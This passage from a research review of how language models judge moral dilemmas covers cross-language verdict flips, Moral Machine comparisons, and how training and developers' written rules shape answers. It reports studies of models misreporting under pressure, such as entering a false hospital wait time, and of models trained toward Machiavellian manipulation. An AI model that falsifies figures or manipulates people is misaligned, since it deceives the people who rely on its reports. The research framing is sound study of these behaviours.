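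For moral questions, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *MoReBench*, which replaced three models' own thinking with arguments that experts had written for 30 dilemmas. The models changed their choice in 1% to 10% of cases when the argument supported their original choice, and in 81% to 92% when it supported the other option.

The developers conclude that written thinking is probably faithful in moral cases, meaning that it reflects how a model reaches its answer. The experiment shows that the text before an answer can strongly affect that answer, but not why a model writes one argument rather than another when nobody interferes. The models may also have followed the conclusion of each inserted argument regardless of the reasons given for it. Removing the conclusions would help to show whether the reasons had an effect.

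*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. Models in the study sometimes acted against their own moral judgment when they had an incentive to do so. Before the models acted, the researchers asked them either to think about what was morally at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. The researchers estimate that the gap between judgment and action was about 28% smaller in OLMo-3 and 70% smaller in Llama 3.1 when the models thought about the stakes than when they restated the situation. OLMo-3 often ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, which may have weakened the effect. Both groups of replies had the same length limit, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

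Written reasoning doesn't make verdicts stable, however. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation first changed many verdicts. They also tested four reasoning models, which still changed 19% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed. In their visible reasoning, three of these models rechecked their conclusions most often in the least stable cases. Where the models rechecked under all three formats, they gave the same verdict 38% of the time, compared with 76% where they never rechecked. The rechecking probably didn't cause the instability, since different models tended to recheck the same cases, which suggests those cases were harder.

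Madur's comparison seems to suggest the opposite, because turning reasoning on rarely changed a model's majority verdict. The two results are compatible with the *MoReBench* experiment if models usually write arguments for the option they would have chosen anyway. The written argument can then determine the answer even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

None of these experiments shows that the particular reasons a model states explain its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a justification is useful only if the model would give the same consideration weight in similar cases. For example, a model that saves five doctors "because they contribute more to society" should become less willing to save them when the other group contributes just as much. If its choice stays the same and only the stated reason changes, the first reason probably didn't determine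 the choice.

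## Differences between languages and between models

A chatbot may judge a dilemma differently when it is described in Chinese rather than English. The cause could be the wording, since no translation matches the original exactly. It could be the reasoning, because a model given a Chinese prompt often reasons in Chinese too. Or the Chinese text could suggest a Chinese family or workplace, where other norms apply. An experimenter who only asks each question once in each language changes all three at once, and so can't tell which caused the difference.

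### Varying the story and the reasoning separately

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the languages of the story and the reasoning independently. They used 847 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine reasoning models judged whether the writer of each story had acted wrongly. Each model read every story in English and in Chinese, and was instructed to reason about each version in English and, separately, in Chinese. These everyday conflicts don't systematically set duty against total welfare, so the results show how stable the verdicts are, not whether a model is more utilitarian in one language.

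The table gives the percentage of verdicts on the Reddit posts that flipped between English and Chinese.

| Model | Only the story's language changed | Only the reasoning language changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 21B | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Magistral Medium | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| GLM-4.6 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
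| Grok 4 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 14 | 17 |

Some of these verdicts would probably have flipped without any change of language. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold such posts in English from another point of view, about a quarter of the verdicts changed. Translation rewrites every sentence, so Claude's 13% may have little to do with Chinese in particular. To find out, researchers would need to compare that figure with the share of verdicts that flip after a thorough rewrite in English.

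Li and colleagues attribute about twice as much of the change in moral judgments to the reasoning language as to the story's language. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts against the writer by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the story's language moved it by 3.5 points. The ratio was almost the same for the Chinese dilemmas.

Changing the reasoning language affected a model's overall severity more than changing the story's language did, but it didn't flip more verdicts. On the Reddit posts, changing either language flipped about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped 16%, compared with 13% for the reasoning language. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the measure of overall severity. Changing the story's language made some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, while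 about two-thirds of the flips from switching the reasoning to Chinese went in the writer's favour.

The language of the reasoning also may not have caused the shift towards leniency. The instruction to reason in Chinese told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", which assigns a role as well as a language. Ernie's results suggest that the role matters. When Ernie read the Chinese-source dilemmas in Chinese, it never followed the instruction to reason in English, but it condemned the writer in 44% of cases under that instruction and in 32% under the instruction to reason in Chinese.

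The factor of two is a rough estimate. Six of the nine models reasoned in English more than 90% of the time when instructed to. For those six, changing the reasoning language moved the share of harsh verdicts by 5.2 points and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5. Some of the published figures also conflict. Grok's share of harsh verdicts on the Reddit posts reportedly moved by 19 points when only the reasoning language changed, which is impossible if only 12% of its verdicts flipped.

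### Culture and translation

The language of a prompt can lead a model to apply the norms of an associated culture, as happened with one of the Reddit posts. A woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their apartment, to stop showering together. When the story and reasoning were in English, a model blamed her for imposing a needless restriction on guests under great stress. When both were in Chinese, it sided with her and explained that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture", although nothing in the English post places the family in China.

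Li and colleagues tried to remove this influence by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical principles as in English. Compared with plain Chinese instructions, this reduced the share of flipped verdicts from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. The test used only 30 stories, so Claude's improvement is about one story. A better test of culture would name the country in both languages and vary it.

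The study also estimated how much each model's verdicts depended on moral concerns such as care, equality and loyalty. The order of importance stayed similar across the language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues infer that the models keep the same priorities and apply them more leniently in Chinese. They also conclude that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks", but they base this on three cases chosen because the verdict and the reasons had changed a lot. The correlation is better evidence because it draws on all the stories.

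Translation could explain many of the flips in judgment that followed a change in the story's language. The translators were language models instructed to adapt cultural details where appropriate, and one replaced YouTube with the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. In another published pair of excerpts, a woman lives with her mother, who pays many of her bills. The Chinese excerpt adds that the woman is about sixty, which could easily make her look worse. Translation can't explain the effect of the reasoning language, because the model reads the same story whichever language it reasons in.

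When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models, the average shifts were similar to the original ones, at 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the story's language. This makes it unlikely that one translator produced the overall pattern. It doesn't show that translation left individual verdicts unchanged, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in these averages too.

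### Crash dilemmas in 107 languages

A model that changes its answers between languages might be following the views of the people who speak them. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars to compare 19 models with people. The human data consisted of about 40 million choices, and the researchers kept data from the 130 countries with at least 100 participants.

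The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English and translated them into the other languages with Google Translate. They presented each dilemma with its options in both orders. Because many models refuse to answer such questions, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, up to the words "it should save", and had the model complete it.

For each language, they calculated how often a model saved humans over pets, the larger group over the smaller, the young over the old, women over men, fitter people over less fit people, and people of higher status over people of lower status. The misalignment score is the distance between these six shares and the corresponding human shares:

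misalignment = √((*p*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*p*₆ − *h*₆)²)

Here *p* is the model's share and *h* the human share, both between 0 and 1. The score can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). The average across languages, which gives more weight to those with more speakers, was lowest for Llama 3.1 70B (0.55) and highest for GPT-4o-mini (1.45). GPT-4 scored 0.81. GPT-4o-mini did badly mainly because its preferences were nearly all-or-nothing, whereas people were divided.

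Jin and colleagues conclude that few models match human preferences well. According to the human figures in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, people save humans and larger groups in roughly 80% of cases, the young in 75%, people of higher status in 65%, fitter people in 60% and women in 55%. Random answers would score about 0.53 against these figures, slightly better than the best of the 19 models. Llama 3.1 70B clearly does have preferences, but the score heavily penalises strong preferences where people are almost indifferent, such as Llama's choice to save women 85% of the time.

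The same figures suggest that Llama's answers don't follow local opinion. Averaged over all languages, its six preferences are only about 0.3 from the human averages, and nearly all of that comes from gender. Measured language by language, the distance averages 0.55. The two distances would be about equal if Llama's answers shifted between languages as people's do, so most of the variation between languages seems to move its answers further from those of the people who speak them.

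The researchers also sorted languages into four groups by Llama's answers, and the groups don't seem to follow cultural regions. Dutch is grouped with Hausa, Maori and Tamil; German with Bengali and Swahili; and English with Arabic, Korean and Chinese.

Comparing a model's answers with local opinion is also difficult because languages don't correspond neatly to countries. Spanish prompts have to represent both Spain and Mexico, and English prompts both Australia and Nigeria. A model's one set of English answers can't match the preferences of every English-speaking country.

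Poor translation or comprehension could account for some of the variation. The group that includes Dutch also contains many languages with little text online, such as Hawaiian and Hmong, and it is the only group in which Llama didn't always save humans over pets. Poor comprehension would make a model's choices more random, so it would save more pets even if it didn't value animals more highly.

Jin and colleagues had online workers rate the translations for 44 of the languages, leaving the other 63 without human ratings. Most ratings were good, but Amharic got 2.0 out of 5 and Polish 2.3, each from a single rater. The ratings are rather noisy, since even English, which needed no translation, averaged 4.5.

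Rewording a prompt within a single language can also change a model's choice. In a check with two Llama 3 models and 14 languages, pairs of paraphrases led to the same choice 81% of the time. This variation again makes it hard to attribute a difference between languages to their speakers' values.

The study found no sign that models' judgments match people's less closely in less widely spoken languages. The correlation between misalignment and number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every model. This is limited evidence of equal treatment, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hindi, for example, has far more speakers than German but much less text online. Random answers also score about 0.53, so a model could understand a language badly and still get one of the better scores.

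*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, concludes from multilingual and Moral Machine studies that models have systematic Western-centred biases. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't fit that description well, because its judgments were closer to people's in Chinese (a distance of 0.38) and Arabic (0.54) than in English (0.58) or Spanish (0.68).

### The foreign-language effect in people

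People's moral judgments can also change with the language they use, but psychologists have mainly studied the effect of using a foreign language. People tend to give more utilitarian judgments in a language they learned later in life than in their native language, which is known as the foreign-language effect.

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people were more willing to push the stranger in the footbridge case when they read it in a foreign language. In the larger experiment, with 725 students, 18% would push in their native language and 44% in a foreign one. In the switch case, the language made almost no difference (81% and 80%). If the foreign language had just made people answer more randomly, support for pulling the switch should have fallen towards 50%.

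The experiment also separated the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of culture. Among native Spanish speakers, 19% would push in Spanish and 47% in English. Among native English speakers, 18% would push in English and 40% in Spanish. If moral norms associated with English or Spanish had caused the difference, the same language should have increased pushing in both groups.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, also found the effect in the footbridge case but not in the switch case. However, their results count against the emotional explanation, because the foreign language weakened emotions in both cases and the weaker emotions didn't account for the change in judgment. Geipel and colleagues instead propose that people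 using a foreign language have less access to their knowledge of social and moral norms.

Later research suggests that the effect is much smaller than the 26 points in the original experiment. Gawronski and Ng describe a meta-analysis that found a significant effect only in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case, where it was below the usual threshold for a small effect. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect among 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish fluently since childhood. That result is consistent with the original one, because neither language was foreign to them. In Costa's experiment, too, the effect was smaller among more proficient speakers.

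Li and colleagues draw a weak parallel between language models and bilingual people, who both judge differently in another language. The models became more lenient towards people in everyday conflicts, which isn't the same as becoming more willing to kill one person to save five. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, had one of the largest shifts towards leniency when it reasoned in Chinese, which is hardly a foreign language for it.

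Jin's crash dilemmas can't test for the effect either, because they don't involve using one person's body to save others. A proper test would give a model the switch and footbridge cases in both languages it handles well and languages it handles badly, and check whether support for pushing, but not for flipping the switch, is higher in the weaker languages.

Even if a model did answer moral questions differently in its weaker languages, the reason might be unrelated to morality. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ordinary reasoning problems in English, Hebrew and Russian, and the models' accuracy also varied with the language.

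### Size, developer and version

Differences between models are similarly hard to attribute to one cause, because a newer model from another company usually differs in size too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on nine preferences, including those for larger groups, pedestrians and people who obey the signal. Among open models, larger ones tended to have preferences closer to people's, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The distance was 0.7 to 0.8 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and between 1.1 and 1.6 for most of the smaller Llama models.

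Commercial models were closer to people than open models were, with a median distance of 0.9 compared with 1.2. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9, so size explains the gap better than whether a model is open.

Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to people's moral judgments. Claude Sonnet's distance from them fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. Llama's size didn't change, so something in its training must have made the difference.

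Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured passengers over pedestrians, while Claude 3 Haiku, from the same generation, favoured pedestrians. Results from one Claude model are therefore not enough to describe the moral tendencies of Claude models in general.

Models whose judgments are closer to people's overall are not necessarily more or less utilitarian. o1-mini almost always saved the larger group, which people do less consistently, yet its judgments were closer to people's overall than GPT-4o's were (a distance of 0.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.0). GPT-4o favored larger groups about as strongly as people do, but it favored pedestrians and people who obey the law much more strongly than people do.

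Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Distance from people fell with size roughly according to a power law:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Takemoto then estimated the effects of size, release date and reasoning together, allowing for differences between model families.

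Release date made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for model size, but 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. Reasoning brought models' judgments closer to people's, especially for small models. The fitted equation implies that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion.

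A typical model family differed from the average by only about 4%, whereas individual models typically differed from the equation's prediction by about 23%. However, the analysis had just five families (DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other"). Because "Other" combined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the analysis can't show whether those two companies' models differ from each other. The sizes of those models are also estimates, because neither company publishes them.

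The scaling law may arise partly because larger models are less likely to choose by label, which could bring their answers closer to people's even if their moral preferences stayed the same. The 2026 study kept the method of Takemoto's first study, in which a preference for the label "Case 1" or "Case 2" could be mistaken for a moral preference. Of the models Oh and Demberg tested, the largest depended on labels the least.

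Some of the small models' results look like preferences for a particular answer label. In the 52-model comparison, a model with no preferences would be at a distance of about 1.1 from the human figures, but the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 were about 2.0 away. They favoured humans over pets and smaller groups over larger ones, as a model that preferred the label "Case 2" would. The 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 favoured pets and men, as a model that preferred "Case 1" would. Repeating the experiment with balanced labels would show how much of the relationship with model size remains.

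In other tests, larger models in the same family also tended to score lower on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and show less omission bias, so size is unlikely to matter only through these labels. These findings don't show a general shift towards either moral theory.

### Models from different countries

In *The Morality of Probability*, O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers pass on the values of their own societies, which should make Chinese and American models give noticeably different answers. Six models of different cultural origin rated outcomes representing five moral frameworks across 18 dilemmas. All six gave their highest ratings to outcomes that expressed care or virtue and consistently marked down libertarian ones. O'Doherty and colleagues call the agreement strikingly consistent.

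The result counts against the idea that a model's country of origin largely determines its moral ratings, but six models are too few to rule out national differences. Agreement about care and virtue also doesn't show whether the models would agree about sacrificing one person to save five, since a deontologist and a utilitarian could both rate a caring outcome highly.

The English and Chinese experiment gives a similar result. DeepSeek R1 and Ernie both come from Chinese companies, but of the nine models, DeepSeek changed its verdicts least often when the story's language changed and Ernie most often. Size might explain the difference, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Ernie has 21 billion. However, Qwen3, with 235 billion, changed its verdicts slightly more often than the much smaller GPT-OSS.

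## How training shifts the answers

Changes in training between versions 3 and 3.1 moved the smallest Llama 3 model further from people's choices in crash dilemmas. To find the cause of a shift like this, researchers compare copies of the same model from before and after a training stage. Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot shows the combined effect of post-training, which is everything the developer did in between. Comparing copies saved after instruction tuning and after preference tuning can narrow the cause to one stage. Researchers can also give copies of one base model different post-training and see whether the results differ.

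These comparisons require the base model or the intermediate copies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those for their main chatbots, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the chatbots people normally use.

### The base model and the chatbot

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of omission bias and yes–no bias. They tested the base model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had made by training Llama further on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not.

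Centaur also had further training but doesn't show the biases, so further training doesn't inevitably produce them. The training data matters, and Centaur learned from people's answers, which show little yes–no bias.

The base model's result is harder to interpret because its answers may be closer to chance. Base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, and a model that answers "yes" half the time to every question would show neither bias even if it had no moral view. To show that post-training damaged a coherent view, researchers would need to find that the base model favoured the same outcome however they worded the question.

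Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases were caused by Meta's efforts to produce what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. The earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, says only that the biases "likely arise from" this training. The cautious wording is better, because the comparison covers one model family and treats all of Meta's post-training as a single step. The two biases, or even parts of one bias, may also have different origins. Huang found that a yes–no bias can come from the answer word or from its position, and a comparison of whole models can't show which the training introduced.

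Post-training may also bring out tendencies that a base model already has. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this for cognitive biases, which are departures from rational decision-making, by swapping instruction data between different base models. The resulting patterns of bias depended mostly on the base model rather than the instruction data. The study didn't cover moral dilemmas, but it shows that a bias first seen in a chatbot need not have originated in its post-training.

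*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that seven base models already internally distinguished five kinds of moral concern in moral language, and that post-training changed those distinctions differently across model families.

### Two chatbots from one base model

Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure* keeps the base model fixed and measures how often models choose an act they judge to be wrong. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report the true figure. When prompted to act in Dana's place, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

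Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chatbot also acted against its own judgment more often under such pressure. Tülu 3, which Ai2 built from the same base model, showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. Because the two models share a base, the difference must come from post-training. In OLMo-3, the gap was already present after instruction tuning, and preference tuning did not enlarge it.

These results don't explain omission bias, because acting against one's own judgment is neither a deontological nor a utilitarian tendency. The same design could explain it, though. If Meta's chatbot preferred inaction and Tülu 3 did not, researchers would know to look for the cause in the differences between the two developers' data and methods.

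Chatbots normally receive prompts in a format that marks the user's turn and the model's. Reblitz-Richardson also found that, in scenarios with nothing at stake, removing this format reversed the gap between judgment and action in the two Ai2 models but not in Meta's chatbot. A researcher who gives a base model and a chatbot the same plain text may therefore measure the effect of an unfamiliar format as well as the effect of training.

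### Assistant training and human-like answers

Cheung's result fits a broader pattern. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 26 million answers that 208,021 people had given in psychology experiments. For each answer, they calculated the probability a model had assigned to the person's choice. Instruction-tuned models predicted people's choices less well than their base models did, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models were worse by 0.14.

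The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved between generations. Chatbots tend to give less varied answers than people do, which would lower their scores, but Binz and colleagues found that chatbots also correctly guessed fewer of people's answers. Centaur, again in contrast, predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on experiments outside its training data.

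The collection includes the Moral Machine and Cheung's dilemmas about omission, but most of the experiments are about other topics, such as gambling, memory and recognising words. A worse fit to people's answers also doesn't show whether a model has become more utilitarian or more deontological. About four-fifths of the visitors to Awad's website would divert the trolley in the switch case. A model that was certain everyone would make this utilitarian choice would predict the visitors poorly, and so would a model that was certain nobody would.

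### Before and after preference tuning

Samway and colleagues compared models at two stages of post-training. They gave their 640 crash dilemmas to two copies of each of four open models. The developers had published one copy after instruction tuning and the other after preference tuning with DPO.

After preference tuning, the three larger models gave more deontological rationales. On a scale from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist), the score for rationales fell from 0.26 to 0.15 in OLMo 2 32B, from 0.04 to −0.10 in OLMo 2 13B, and from −0.07 to −0.12 in Tülu 3 70B. In the smallest model, AMD's Instella 3B, it rose from 0.26 to 0.33. But all four models chose to save the larger group more often after tuning. The larger-group score rose from 0.59 to 0.65 in OLMo 2 13B, from 0.80 to 0.88 in Tülu 3, and from 0.50 to 0.62 in Instella.

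In the larger models, the rationales moved towards deontology while the verdicts moved towards the utilitarian option. This difference is less surprising because dilemmas with groups of equal size count towards the balance of rationales but not towards the larger-group score.

Suppose a model saves a doctor instead of a homeless man because the doctor will contribute more to society. After preference tuning, it writes that both lives have equal worth and picks one at random. Its rationales now count as more deontological, but its larger-group score doesn't change because there was one person on each side. The same reasoning can lead it to save five people instead of one, which raises the score. In Samway's data, models that cited equality more often tended to save more people. Learning to treat people equally instead of ranking them could make a model's rationales look more deontological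 and its choices more utilitarian, without the model adopting or abandoning either moral theory.

The verdicts may also have changed because the models became better at the task. Instella's original score of 0.50 is what a model would get by ignoring group size. If we assume, as before, that a model either saves the larger group because of the content or picks by position, Instella's later score of 0.62 means that it responds to the content in 24% of dilemmas. On the same assumption, OLMo 2 13B went from 18% to 30% and Tülu 3 from 60% to 76%. Samway and colleagues suggest instead that the preference data may favour saving larger groups. Testing the models with the options in both orders, before and after preference tuning, would help distinguish these explanations.

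Samway and colleagues also suggest that optimising for human preferences may reinforce rule-based considerations. For Tülu 3, though, Ai2 had GPT-4o rather than people rate most of the competing answers, on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. If Tülu 3 learned its deontological rationales from those comparisons, they may have come from GPT-4o.

### How much preference tuning can change

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to look at instruction tuning first. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral.

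Instruction tuning changed the models' positions early and sometimes by a lot. Tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised neutral replies by only 1 point and supportive replies by 15.

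GPT-3.5 often avoided taking sides, and the models that learned from its conversations did the same. Models may likewise have learned some of their non-answers to moral dilemmas by imitating replies that withhold a verdict, without any rule or rater flagging the question as dangerous.

Preference tuning on a standard dataset generally changed models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar positions. Some changes were still substantial, though Bhatia and colleagues call them minimal. With one method, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference tuning could reshape a model's positions, and the result depended on both the method and the data.

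The study used political questions, so it can't show where verdicts on trolley cases come from. But it is evidence against assuming that preference tuning must be responsible for a chatbot's moral tendencies. It also suggests that Samway's results for DPO may not hold for other methods or comparisons. Training a model to reason can also affect its judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of OLMo at two sizes, and the effects varied with size.

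### Rewarding a moral theory directly

Researchers have also deliberately trained models towards a moral theory, which shows the effect of a known moral reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each player gains by defecting.

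Under the deontological reward, the model lost points for breaking one norm, which was not to defect against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. The utilitarian reward is then 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if one player defects and 2 if both do. The deontological reward did not depend on these totals, only on the model's move and its opponent's previous move.

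Both rewards could teach cooperation, even to a model that Tennant and colleagues had first trained to be selfish. They then tested the trained models on four other games. The model with the utilitarian reward kept cooperating even where this lowered the total payoff and a utilitarian would have defected. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total. The prisoner's dilemma alone would not have revealed this, because cooperating was the best way to raise the total in that game.

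*MoralReason* (2025) applies the same approach to written dilemmas. Reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen base model's agreement with utilitarian answers from 0.207 to 0.964 on dilemmas it had not been trained on. Training for deontological answers raised agreement with those answers from 0.207 to 0.657. The utilitarian target was apparently easier to learn, perhaps because counting the people affected carries over to new cases more easily than working out which duty applies. Part of both increases may simply come from the base model learning to answer in the required format.

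*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead starts from a finished chatbot, GPT-4o. The researchers used choices from a prisoner's dilemma to train one copy to maximise its own payoff and another to combine its own payoff with a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then gave both copies crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o for safety, so any refusals or cautious verdicts in the crash dilemmas may come from that earlier training.

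Training that makes a model more willing to harm people doesn't necessarily make it more utilitarian. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained to show antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. The Machiavellian versions accepted 71.2% of harmful acts that would do more good than harm, up from 49.6% before the training, and 54.0% of those that would do more harm than good, up from 22.3%.

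By the process dissociation formulas, sensitivity to the prohibition on harm (*D*) fell from about 0.69 in the original models to 0.35 in the Machiavellian versions, and sensitivity to outcomes (*U*) fell from about 0.27 to 0.17. The training mainly weakened the objection to harm, and it also made the models less responsive to whether the harm did any good. A test with only the first type of dilemma would show these changes as a large utilitarian shift.

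### Refusals, raters and written rules

The experiments with moral rewards show that training can produce deontological or utilitarian answers, but they don't explain why ordinary chatbots, which nobody trained to follow either theory, often refuse to sacrifice one person.

Training to refuse harmful requests may be one cause. Himmelreich uses it to explain GPT-4o's low rate of utilitarian answers in the switch case. If so, the effect should be strongest where the wording is violent or the user seems to be asking for advice. Such training doesn't easily explain why models prefer inaction when deciding whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate.

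Another possibility is that the people who compare answers prefer cautious ones. A reply that recommends doing nothing rarely looks outrageous, and a rater who sees one question at a time can't notice that a model answers "no" to both a question and its reverse. Maier says of evaluation in general that ratings of individual answers are not enough to detect such biases. In their paper, quoted by 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues warn that the preferences of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". Raters' preference for caution would explain everyday cases as well as violent ones, but the results from Tülu 3 and *Value Drifts* leave it unclear how much human raters contribute.

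Developers' written rules are a third possible cause of the shift, and the largest companies now publish theirs. These rules combine prohibitions that hold whatever the benefits of breaking them with instructions to weigh competing considerations.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. These prohibitions have the structure of deontological norms, because they limit Claude's own actions and don't give it a goal to promote. For example, Claude must never assist a biological attack, but it doesn't have to do whatever would prevent one. Anthropic points out that Claude can always obey every prohibition at once by refusing.

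For most other decisions, Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment, considering how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and what good the answer would do. Anthropic also treats needless refusal as a real downside. Honesty is close to a fixed rule. Claude should basically never lie, even to spare someone's feelings, but lying is not on Anthropic's list of absolute prohibitions.

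OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions from late 2025, ranks instructions by authority. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change lower-ranked defaults but cannot override the highest rules, which are mostly prohibitions. If two of the highest rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This is the most direct written support for a preference for inaction in any of these documents, but it applies only to a narrow set of cases.

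Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, always puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing a task. According to the magazine THE Journal, a model would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it can't have caused any of the answers in the studies so far.

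Timing also counts against the other two documents as an explanation. Cheung and colleagues tested Claude 3.5, which Anthropic released well before the 2026 constitution, although Anthropic had trained earlier models with a shorter set of principles. Llama 3.1 showed the same biases even though Meta did not train it on Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents. Written rules may have more influence on newer models, but they can't be the only source of the preference for inaction.

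The rules also concern a chatbot's own conduct, and none of them covers whether a bystander may divert a trolley. They could explain a deontological verdict on that case only if a model extended a prohibition on what it may help with to a judgment about what other people may do.

Reblitz-Richardson provides some evidence that models give stated rules considerable weight. In a separate set of scenarios, a written rule required someone's approval before an act, but waiting for approval would harm a person who wasn't present. Asking OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B to think about the moral stakes still moved them towards following the rule. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the effect was about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios, and the model moved towards contacting the person who could give approval. These results show how a model can reach a deontological verdict by deferring to whatever rule it is given,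 even one that protects nobody. Because the rule was part of the scenario, they don't show that rules from training have the same effect.

### The comparison that is missing

No published comparison has separated refusal training, raters' preferences and written rules as causes of deontological answers. That would require training several copies of one base model, changing only one part of the training at a time. One copy could be trained on the usual data without examples of refusing harmful requests. Others could be trained on comparisons by raters with different moral views, or with and without a written constitution. Each copy would then need to answer dilemmas that reverse both the default and the meaning of "yes", and dilemmas in which a norm sometimes requires action.

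Each explanation predicts a different result for such a test. If refusal training is the main cause, leaving it out should reduce non-answers and objections to violent acts but hardly affect answers to the roommate question. If cautious raters are the main cause, the preference for inaction should grow during preference tuning and depend on who the raters were. If written rules matter most, the constitution should make a model more responsive to norms, including those that require action, so the model would grab the falling man's arm as well as refuse to push the stranger.

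## Instructing a model to follow a theory and looking for one inside it

The tests so far mostly measured a model's default tendency, which is how it answers when nobody tells it which moral theory to use. Whether it can apply a theory on request is a separate question.

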